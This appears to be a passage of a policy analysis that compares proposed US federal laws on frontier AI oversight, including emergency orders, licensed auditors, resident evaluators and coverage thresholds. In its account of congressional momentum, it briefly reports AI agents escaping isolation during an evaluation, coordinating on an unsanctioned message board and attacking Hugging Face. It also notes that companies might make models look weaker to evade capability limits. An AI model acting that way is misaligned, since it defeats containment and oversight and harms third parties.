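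Bullock makes a better argument for federal action, which is that the federal government has far more money and technical expertise than any state, and needs years to build an agency that could manage a serious AI risk. Without a law, he warns, the executive branch will improvise, as it did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5. He judges the draft's federal provisions the best yet proposed, but thinks its preemption of state laws makes it harmful on balance. He expects that most of the AI safety community would support the draft, or at least stay neutral, if it preempted only state laws on frontier safety.

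The sponsors do not appear to have introduced the full draft by early December 2026, but parts of it moved separately. The proposal to codify CAISI went forward in Obernolte's stand-alone bill. The audits and transparency reports reappeared in July in the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), an August opinion piece, urged lawmakers not to let the dispute over preemption block the rest.

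## The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals: power to block a model

The June draft of the Great American AI Act gave the Commerce Department no way of its own to stop a company from using or releasing a dangerous model. On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend such a model. Three House members outlined the SAFE AI Act on November 19, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

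Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Romney's 2024 bill had proposed a similar office, but the Senate never acted on it. The new proposals differ mainly in when the government could block a model. None has become law.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
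|---|---|---|---|
| Main control | Emergency orders against models that present an imminent catastrophic risk | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Government evaluators inside companies, plus emergency authority |
| Stronger state laws | Overridden in three areas in July, preserved in the revised version | Preserved | Preserved |
| Sponsors | Three Republicans and three Democrats (July bill) | Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |
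| Stage in early December 2026 | Introduced in July, since revised | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |

### What changed in Congress

Bullock dates the shift in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. He finds it clearest among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. Companies were also asking for federal rules by then. OpenAI published its own blueprint in June, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

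In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

Supporters of regulation now had a concrete example to cite. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a September markup and wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were close to introducing their own AI safety bill. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let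 the government block unsafe models. This was probably the bill that Cruz was negotiating with Klobuchar and Thune. It was not among the three major proposals that Transformer counted in December.

The Hugging Face attack is a better argument for monitoring models inside companies than for requiring approval before release, since OpenAI had not released the agents. Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act addresses internal use most directly, though the FRONTIER Act also covers it. Other members of Congress, including Ted Lieu, wanted an emergency shutdown power without a testing program. Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

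### The FRONTIER Act: a regulator beside CAISI

Obernolte is the first sponsor of H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the same six members who released the June draft. The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

The June draft had a subtitle on CAISI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, does not mention the center. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license the private auditors and receive the incident reports. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation.

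The July bill therefore bypasses CAISI. The center could keep testing models by agreement, and Obernolte's separate bill, H.R. 9363, would put it into law. But the under secretary would have no duty to consult CAISI's scientists or share reports with them. The department could end up with two offices studying the same model, with the experienced testers in the office that lacks the legal powers.

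The bill sorts developers into three tiers. The upper two depend on revenue and AI spending, both counted over the previous 36 months (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
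| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Also retain a licensed auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough |

The bottom tier has no revenue test, so a well-funded start-up with no revenue would have to report on its models, which the June draft would not have required. The start-up would not need a safety framework until its revenue passed $50 million, however much it spent.

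The sponsors' reasons include sparing smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape," according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, preferred uniform national standards to different rules in fifty states.

The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That fits the fear of regulating small companies, but the office could not respond if more efficient training allowed dangerous models to fall below the thresholds, the problem MIRI raised in 2024.

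### Who would review the frameworks

The under secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers would have to publish and follow their frameworks within a year of enactment or 90 days after reaching that tier, whichever came later. Officials would not approve each framework. An auditor would check each year whether the company had "substantially complied" with its own framework. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the company or accept payment that depended on the result.

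Only very large developers would have the quality of their plan assessed. They would hire one of the licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) proposed in the June draft, and it would report at least every six months. The IVO would also examine models that the company used only internally. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of the IVO's reports, which the June draft would have kept confidential.

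The duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the under secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client. This solves a problem in the June draft, which might have required developers to hire licensed auditors before any existed. It also makes the start date uncertain, and the duty would never begin if the office licensed no one. If the office wrote its rules in six months and issued a license three months later, a very large developer might have no IVO until 21 months after enactment.

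The government also could not test a model without the developer's consent. The under secretary could order an extra IVO assessment of a very large developer, for example after a serious incident, and read the auditor's supporting material. A developer in the next tier down would face only the annual check on whether it had kept its promises.

A company that breaks the reporting or framework rules could be penalized up to $1 million per violation per day, as in the June draft. However, the July bill states no penalty for rejecting an IVO's recommendations. A company could meet its duty to reply by telling its auditor that it planned to do nothing. The government would then need to show either that the framework broke a Commerce regulation or that the model was dangerous enough for an emergency order.

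### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The covered catastrophes are close to those in the June draft but also include help in making cyber weapons. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could issue a narrow order, such as one that lets vetted security researchers use a model but keeps it from the public, or one that allows the model only with certain safeguards. Romney's bill did not provide for such partial restrictions. An order would also cover later versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by retraining the model under another name.

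Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on June 1. The developer has until June 11 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The provisional order lapses by July 16. A final order issued by then lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, making a new finding before each renewal.

Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger were too imminent. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order followed. A company could therefore have a model blocked for six weeks before a judge considered the quality of the evidence. It could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

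Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, about 18 percent of a day's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. The emergency power has no delayed start, so the Secretary could apparently use it from the day the bill became law, long before the first IVO had examined a model.

The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending," and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material possibility of disaster. A Secretary could argue that the risk is present as soon as the model exists, even if the disaster might be years away. A court might well read the clause more strictly, but the bill's definition favors the Secretary's reading.

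As under the June draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the Secretary would have had to find an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in property losses. A framework must cover protecting model weights from theft, but it is not expressly required to cover keeping a model contained during tests, which is why Subramanyam wanted to add something about containment.

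### The revised bill

Outside groups mostly welcomed the July text. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, one supporter called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date, while another wanted clearer auditing provisions and asked Congress not to override state laws until their federal replacements were ready. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on outside audits, incident reporting and the disclosure of catastrophic risks. This preemption had no end date, whereas the June draft's would have expired after three years.

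Trahan's revised version goes further than that request and would not override stronger state laws at all, according to Transformer's December comparison. This removes many safety advocates' main reason for opposing the June draft, but also much of what the technology industry stood to gain from a federal law.

The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. A company could publish and follow a detailed framework that sets a very high danger threshold for biological weapons. An auditor could criticize the threshold, but no federal rule would limit how much help a model could give with such a weapon. Officials would have to wait for a danger serious enough to justify blocking the model.

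### The MONITOR Act: approval before release

Schiff had been arguing for oversight since September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he warned that developers were losing control of their agents and welcomed that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation." He thought independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas and that Congress should require every company to have them. His announcement of the MONITOR Act, carried by Targeted News Service, presented it as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development.

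Its central rule would require government approval before an advanced model is released. This is closer to the licenses Romney and his colleagues suggested in April 2024 than to their later bill, under which a developer could proceed unless the office objected.

The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose early tests suggest that a new model might help a novice grow a dangerous virus, but the testers need another month to be sure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk or let the release go ahead, whereas an approval rule would make the company wait for the results.

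An approval rule is also the only one of these controls that works reliably for open-weight models, because no order can recall copies once the weights are released. An agency that can withhold approval hardly needs a separate power to require testing, because a developer that refuses access can't sell its product.

Approval at release would still leave the gap that Romney's bill left for models used only inside a company.

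CAISI's scientists would be an obvious source of expertise for an approval office in the same department, because they already know how to test unreleased models. But developers might be more guarded with them if their findings could stop a sale. Schiff introduced the bill with a month left in the 119th Congress, so he will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in January.

### The SAFE AI Act: evaluators inside companies

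Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah sponsor the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), it would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and give the government emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, and Maloy wanted to leave room for Utah to write its own laws.

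The sponsors have since turned the outline into a discussion draft. Transformer reports that, unlike the other proposals, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Resident evaluators would not have to wait for a company to announce a release or report an accident. They could see how a model behaved in testing and internal use, and could notice if a company quietly dropped a test it had promised in its framework. It would have been hard to catch a developer that tested badly with Romney's take-home test, but an evaluator who sits with the testers would have a much better chance. However, evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may come to share their outlook. They would also see valuable secrets, and some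 would later want jobs in the industry. Rotating evaluators between companies would help keep them independent but would expose each of them to more companies' secrets.

The liability rule fits the July attack well because Hugging Face was a third party and OpenAI presumably had not intended its agents to break in. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could seek compensation without relying on a regulator to act.

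Limits on the growth of capabilities would be the most ambitious power in any of these proposals, and probably the hardest to use. They respond to the July statement in which AI company employees asked for ways to pace automated AI development. To enforce them, the regulator would need to measure how fast capabilities are growing. CAISI already places models on a common scale of ability, which could be a starting point. But if the scores determined how fast a company could proceed, the company would have a reason to make its model look weaker, though this would be harder to hide from evaluators with inside access.

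Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after the president signed the bill. The delay would give the department time to hire evaluators and write rules, but two or three generations of models could appear in the meantime.

The draft has one Republican backer. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still consulting experts and working with the relevant committees, so the text may change before they introduce it.

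### Cantwell's new framework

On October 7, 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, whose 2024 bill would have created a voluntary institute, released a framework of six principles to guide Congress and the executive branch in dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). Roll Call put the federal role in testing in its headline (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

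In 2024 Cantwell presented the institute as a way to keep American companies competitive, and in February 2026 S. 3952 kept participation voluntary. Eight months later, she argued for federal action mainly on the grounds of catastrophic risk.

The framework is a set of principles, not a bill, so it gives no agency any power. To make the federal testing role stronger than in her own bills, Cantwell would have to add a duty to hand over a model, a deadline for doing so and a consequence for refusing, all of which those bills lack. The framework matters somewhat because she could chair the Commerce Committee again if her party controls the Senate.

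The June draft had used Young and Cantwell's language on CAISI, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The FRONTIER Act left it out, so the main House bill no longer included the institute Cantwell had tried to protect, even as support for mandatory oversight grew.

### Objections to a power to block

The most common worry about release approval is delay. CAISI estimated in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. A 90-day review like the one in Romney's bill would use up more than a third of that lead if nothing else happened while the company waited. Customers would also have to wait for useful products, and security teams would have to wait for models that could find flaws before attackers did.

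A 90-day review would not set a company's research back by 90 days, because the company can train its next model while officials examine the last one. Officials could also start testing before the company finishes its own checks, and let trusted defenders use the model early, as Executive Order 14409 already encourages. These steps would reduce the harm from the delay but not eliminate it. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because most models would never face one of its emergency orders.

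The shortage of experts is harder to fix. CAISI's current budget would pay for roughly 14 specialists, by the estimate used earlier for the House bills. If an approval took all of them four weeks, they could clear 13 models a year. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that up to 15 companies might exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the team could not have reviewed one model from each in a year.

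Congress could pay for more people, and private auditors could do some of the work. But the July FRONTIER Act authorizes no money for its new office, and its fees would cover only the cost of registering developers. Its sponsors were evidently also unsure whether there are enough independent auditors, since the bill would have the Government Accountability Office report on that every year.

An emergency office with too few experts would miss dangerous models, while an understaffed approval office would delay safe ones. Companies and politicians would soon press the approval office to approve models it had barely examined.

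Some people who otherwise favor strict rules worry that the power to block models could be misused for political ends. A Secretary could threaten to block a company's most profitable model because its chief executive had criticized the president, or because the model gave answers the administration disliked. The Secretary could also ignore a danger at a company with better connections.

The July FRONTIER Act includes several safeguards against this. The Secretary would have to explain a final order in writing, publish it with any necessary redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. But the Secretary would only have to consult the under secretary, and could issue the order over the under secretary's objection. The bill requires a technical assessment for a final order only if the Secretary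 has published methods for making one, so a Secretary who never published methods could issue an order without an assessment. Congress could fix this by requiring CAISI, or another body outside the Secretary's immediate control, to publish its own technical findings before a final order took effect.

An approval system is easier to abuse quietly, because an official can block a release by doing nothing. The company may have no written decision to challenge, and it may not want to sue the office that will judge its next model. A firm deadline, after which the company could go ahead, would limit this leverage, but it would also let unexamined models through whenever the office fell behind.

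The best reply to the fear of misuse is that presidents can already interfere with AI companies under laws written for other purposes, as the administration did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic. Under the July FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency procedure, and a developer could sue if they tried to do so another way. The protection is incomplete because an administration could still cite a different ground, such as ordinary espionage, but it is more than Anthropic had in June.

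## Which agency would get which power

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give the government authority over frontier models, including the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. The table compares the main bills on the three powers. "No" means that a developer could refuse. The FRONTIER Act's row describes the July text.

| Bill | Responsible body | Coverage test | Require testing | Review safety plans | Judge compliance | Penalty | Furthest stage |
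|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178, S. 3952) | AISI, later CAISI, at NIST | None | No | No | No | None | Senate committee approved S. 4178, 2024 |
| H.R. 9497 and H.R. 8516 | Center at NIST | None | No | No | No | None | House committee approved H.R. 9497, 2024 |
| H.R. 9363 | CAISI at NIST | Capabilities, as its director defines them | No | No | No | None | House committee approved it, 2026 |
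| Romney bill (S. 5616) | New Commerce office | Above 10^26 operations | Yes, but the developer runs the test | Could request plans during a review | Yes, and could block a release | Up to $1 million a day; prison for releasing a blocked model | Introduced |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Energy Department | Above 10^26 operations | Yes, with access to weights | Arguably, on request | Only whether the developer cooperated | At least $1 million a day | Introduced |
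| Great American AI Act | CAISI and licensed auditors | 10^26 operations plus revenue | No, but auditors get access | Through auditors | Auditors report, courts decide | Up to $1 million a day | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | New Commerce under secretary and private auditors | 10^26 operations; upper tiers add revenue and AI spending | No, but auditors get access | Through licensed auditors, for the largest developers | Courts decide; Secretary can block an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day; more for breaking an emergency order | Introduced, since revised |
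| MONITOR Act | Commerce regulator | Advanced models | In effect, through approval | Could make approval depend on them | Yes, by refusing approval | Loss of permission to release | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce regulator with evaluators inside companies | Frontier models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Civil penalties; liability to third parties | Discussion draft |

### What the committees have approved

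Three of these bills have cleared a committee: Cantwell's in 2024, and Obernolte's in 2024 and 2026. None of the three would give anyone compulsory power over a developer. The bills that would grant such powers have only been introduced.

Timing explains part of this. Romney and Schiff each introduced a bill in the last weeks of a Congress, and two of the other proposals are still discussion drafts. Only S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act have had a realistic chance of a markup. S. 2938 has gone 14 months without one, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a tracker entry from September, lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after July 23.

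The House Science Committee oversees NIST, so it can approve more work for NIST's scientists on its own. But the FRONTIER Act would regulate companies, and the House also sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, so either committee's chair could hold it up.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved Thune and Klobuchar's bill, which included mandatory AI rules, on the same morning as Cantwell's. But Thune and Klobuchar's bill would not have let the government test an unreleased frontier model.

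The stronger bills also tend to bypass CAISI. The June draft of the Great American AI Act is the exception, but even under it, CAISI would have to ask the Justice Department to take a developer to court.

### One missing test under every bill

Suppose each bill has become law and its duties have taken effect. A developer has taken in $2 billion in each of the past three years and spent $4 billion on AI over the same period. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its published framework promises that before release it will evaluate whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the developer releases the model without doing so.

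Under the Future of AI Innovation Act, if scientists at the institute noticed that a company's launch documents contained no biological test results, they could ask the company about the omission and test the public version of the model. The company would not have to answer, and the bill would not give anyone the power to fine it.

H.R. 9497 and H.R. 8516 would lead to the same result, but they would complicate enforcement of California's SB 53, which already makes large developers follow their published frameworks. If the company told the center that it had skipped the test, California could not use that admission to enforce SB 53.

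H.R. 9363 would require the center's director to evaluate American models, which would make discovery more likely. The director could warn the National Security Council, and the White House could press the company to run the test. The bill would set no penalty if the company refused.

Romney's Senate bill requires developers to run a government-designed evaluation, which must cover biological risk, before releasing a covered model, rather than relying on the company's promise. If the company skipped both that evaluation and its own, the review office would see a new model on the market without having received a notice. The office could fine the company up to $1 million a day, about 18 percent of its daily revenue, and the Attorney General could go to court. If the company skipped only its own evaluation, it would not have broken any rule.

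Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could demand a model's weights and test the model for biological risks itself, so it might learn more about the danger than the developer knew. It could object in its report to the developer and inform Congress, but it could not punish a developer that had cooperated with the program.

The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would make the promise a legal duty. The developer would have to publish a report listing each assessment it had carried out under its framework, with the results. CAISI staff could compare the list with the framework and find the omission on the day of release. An employee might also report it, since the draft would prohibit retaliation against whistleblowers, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. CAISI could order an extra audit, and the US attorney general or a participating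 state could seek up to $1 million a day.

The FRONTIER Act requires a similar report when a model is released. The company's $6 billion in revenue over 36 months would meet the top tier's $5 billion threshold, but its $4 billion in AI spending would fall short of the $10 billion also required. It would therefore face a yearly audit of whether it had kept its promises, but no licensed auditor would judge whether those promises were good enough. If it released the model in March after a January audit, the next audit might be ten months away. The penalties would be the same as under the June draft.

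The Commerce Secretary could not issue an emergency order just because a company skipped the test. The order would require a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and the skipped test would have been the most obvious source of evidence for that finding.

Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator that asked for biological test results could find out before release that a company had not run the test. The regulator could then withhold approval until the company ran it, and releasing the model without approval would be illegal.

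Under the SAFE AI Act, an evaluator inside the company might notice weeks earlier that nobody had scheduled the test. The company could face civil penalties, and the government could use its emergency authority if the model posed a serious and immediate danger. The liability rule might not help victims of a biological attack, because it covers a model's unintended actions and may not apply to a criminal's deliberate use of the model.

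How soon the government learns of the omission matters more than the size of the fine, because the promised test was supposed to show whether the model was dangerous, and a penalty a year later would not show that. Under S. 2938, the government could find out whether the model is dangerous, but the bill would not penalize the company for breaking its promise. The June draft and the FRONTIER Act would allow the government to penalize the company but would not entitle its scientists to run the missing test on an unreleased model.

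### Should the testers also enforce the rules?

Supporters of a non-regulatory NIST argue that companies will share more with scientists who cannot punish them. The voluntary agreements give this argument some support. OpenAI let the institute test o1 before its release, and CAISI has since worked with versions of American models that lack their outer safeguards. A company might hesitate to share those versions with a regulator.

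But developers cooperated even when another part of the Commerce Department had compulsory power over them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which punishes violations of export controls, began demanding reports on safety tests in January 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed their voluntary agreements that August. In July 2026, a month after the administration used export controls against Anthropic, CAISI published an assessment that used special versions of the company's models, although it may have run those tests earlier. Developers will evidently share models even if some federal agencies can harm them, though they may still need to trust the testers.

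Aviation provides better evidence for the argument about candor. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a program for pilots to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. It handed the program to NASA a year later because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally may not use them to punish anyone. Pilots and other aviation workers have filed more than a million reports.

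This protection excludes accidents and crimes, and the FAA can still pursue a violation using evidence from elsewhere. In contrast, the June draft's bar on regulatory use has no exception for accidents or deliberate violations. The Future of Life Institute called the 2024 version of the bar "highly risky" because it would apply even if the information revealed a danger that needed urgent action. The group accepted the Senate bill's exemption from public-records requests as appropriate for a voluntary system, but it wanted testers to be able to warn agencies such as the Defense Department.

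Aviation also shows that a body without enforcement power can still require cooperation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft, which are decisions for the FAA. The board can subpoena records, and the Transportation Department must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days.

NIST already has a similar power in another field. In 2002, after the attack on the World Trade Center, Congress authorized NIST to investigate deadly building failures, enter the sites and subpoena evidence. NIST used this authority after the Champlain Towers South apartment building collapsed in Florida in 2021. Its investigators recommend changes to building codes, and state and local governments decide whether to adopt and enforce them.

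Congress could likewise give CAISI a right to obtain models and safety plans but no right to fine anyone. None of the bills in the table does this. The AI policy blueprint OpenAI published in June comes close, because it would require an evaluation by CAISI without letting CAISI block a release. Khan points out that such a requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Another agency would have to act on the findings, so the law would need to let CAISI share them for that purpose.

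### The case for the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal's choice of the Energy Department makes sense if weapons expertise matters most. According to the Department of Energy AI Act, a 2024 bill whose text appears in AGORA, the department already has 17 national laboratories that together employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. It also has computers for classified work and the government's main data on nuclear weapons.

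That data would be hard for the Commerce Department to replace. The 2024 bill lists the ability to generate classified information among the risks the Energy Department should study. If a model describes part of a nuclear weapon, a weapons scientist with the right clearance could tell whether the description is accurate, but a tester who has never seen a real design may be unable to.

The department also works on a much larger scale than CAISI. The 2024 bill would have set up at least eight AI research centers at the laboratories, each with at least $30 million a year, which is three times CAISI's current maximum appropriation. However, S. 2938 itself authorizes no money.

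The department's advantage is smaller outside nuclear weapons. Its laboratories also study biological threats and cybersecurity, but the National Security Agency has more experience with hacking, and the Department of Health and Human Services knows more about disease outbreaks. CAISI has built tests of hacking and general ability and has already used them on several frontier models. Romney's bill involved eight agencies in designing its evaluation, which fits the range of risks better than relying on one.

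The 2024 bill would also have created a conflict of interest. It would have directed the Energy Department to develop "best-in-class" AI models of its own and seek partnerships with private companies, so the department would have been judging the dangers of a technology it was also building and promoting. The Atomic Energy Commission, one of the department's predecessors, had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up with a 1974 law that created a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

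The government can use the national laboratories without making the Energy Department the regulator. Since 2024 Anthropic has worked voluntarily with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, to test whether its models could reveal dangerous nuclear information. A law could let a Commerce official order a test and have a national laboratory carry it out. Moving the whole program to the Commerce Department would weaken it, however, unless S. 2938's right to demand model weights moved too.

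### A separate office in Commerce

A new regulator within the Commerce Department would keep enforcement out of NIST but in the same department as its scientists. NIST already divides work this way for gas pumps and grocery scales, publishing technical requirements that state and local inspectors enforce.

The division works only if the regulator can use what the scientists find. If Congress passed both H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act, the bar on regulatory use would apply between two offices in the same department. CAISI might learn from a developer's files that the developer had skipped its biological test, but the under secretary could not use those files against it and would have to wait for an auditor to find the same problem.

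Congress would also have to build a functioning office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the July bill, objects that the bill establishes the office in one line of its definitions. In the House text, that line gives the under secretary a title and has the Commerce Secretary appoint them. Romney's bill was much more specific, even requiring the office's staff to have expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

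A Commerce regulator therefore seems the best way to protect NIST's relationship with companies, but only if the law lets the regulator use CAISI's findings and gives it money to hire its own experts, and the July bill does neither.

### The case for private auditors

Rep. Lori Trahan's office claims that private auditors would be more agile. There is some support for this, since they can pay more than the government and hire without its civil service rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, called for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes."

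The market for licensed assessments may be too small for much competition. Khan counts about five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than an audit industry built from scratch. If all five were in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, they might need as few as ten licensed assessments a year in total.

The July bill also weakens the accountability that Freedman wants. Like the June draft, it protects licensed auditors from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. It forbids them to make material misrepresentations but sets no fine, so the main punishment is losing their license.

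Financial auditing offers a possible model for stronger supervision. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies. The board can fine a firm as well as bar it from the work, so it can punish misconduct that does not justify closing the firm.

It also helps if the company does not choose its auditor. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists changed how some factories got their pollution auditors. One group of factories kept the usual system of hiring and paying their own. The others got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

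CAISI could copy most of this by assigning licensed auditors and repeating some of their tests. It would need its own access to the models, which neither the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act guarantees. Private auditors could add staff and new methods to a public evaluator, but the case for replacing it with them is weak because there are only about five companies to check.

### Compute against revenue

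Whichever agency gets the power, the law has to specify which developers it covers. A threshold based on training compute is useful because developers can estimate their compute before training begins. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any later substantial modification, so a company could not avoid coverage by splitting the work into stages.

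But compute is a poor measure of danger for specialized models. Evo 2, a model of DNA that the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion units of genetic code. A common rule of thumb multiplies these figures by six to estimate the number of operations:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

Evo 2's training compute was about one forty-fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Biden's order would have covered the model anyway because the order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Romney's bill, S. 2938, the June draft and the FRONTIER Act lack that second threshold. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data as a precaution, but none of these bills would have required them to.

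Revenue is easier to check and spares universities and small companies, but it is a poor guide to what a company can build. The AI company Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. If a company like that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, the June draft would impose no duties on it until its revenue passed $50 million. The FRONTIER Act would require it to report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a report on the model unless it made the model available to others.

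The FRONTIER Act's spending test does not close this gap, because a developer must also meet the revenue test. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the spending test as a way to focus on heavy investors in AI.

Congress could fix this by covering a developer that meets either test. Under the bill's figures, any developer that had trained a frontier model and spent $1 billion on AI would then need a safety framework, even with no revenue. The law would still not cover Evo 2 unless it also set a lower compute threshold for biological models, like the one in Biden's order.

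H.R. 9363 lets CAISI's director define coverage by capability instead of setting fixed numbers. That comes closer to measuring danger, but a developer may not know what its model can do until someone has tested it. This uncertainty matters little in a voluntary program. A law with fines would work better if it used a compute or spending threshold to determine who must submit a model, and capability tests to determine what happens next.
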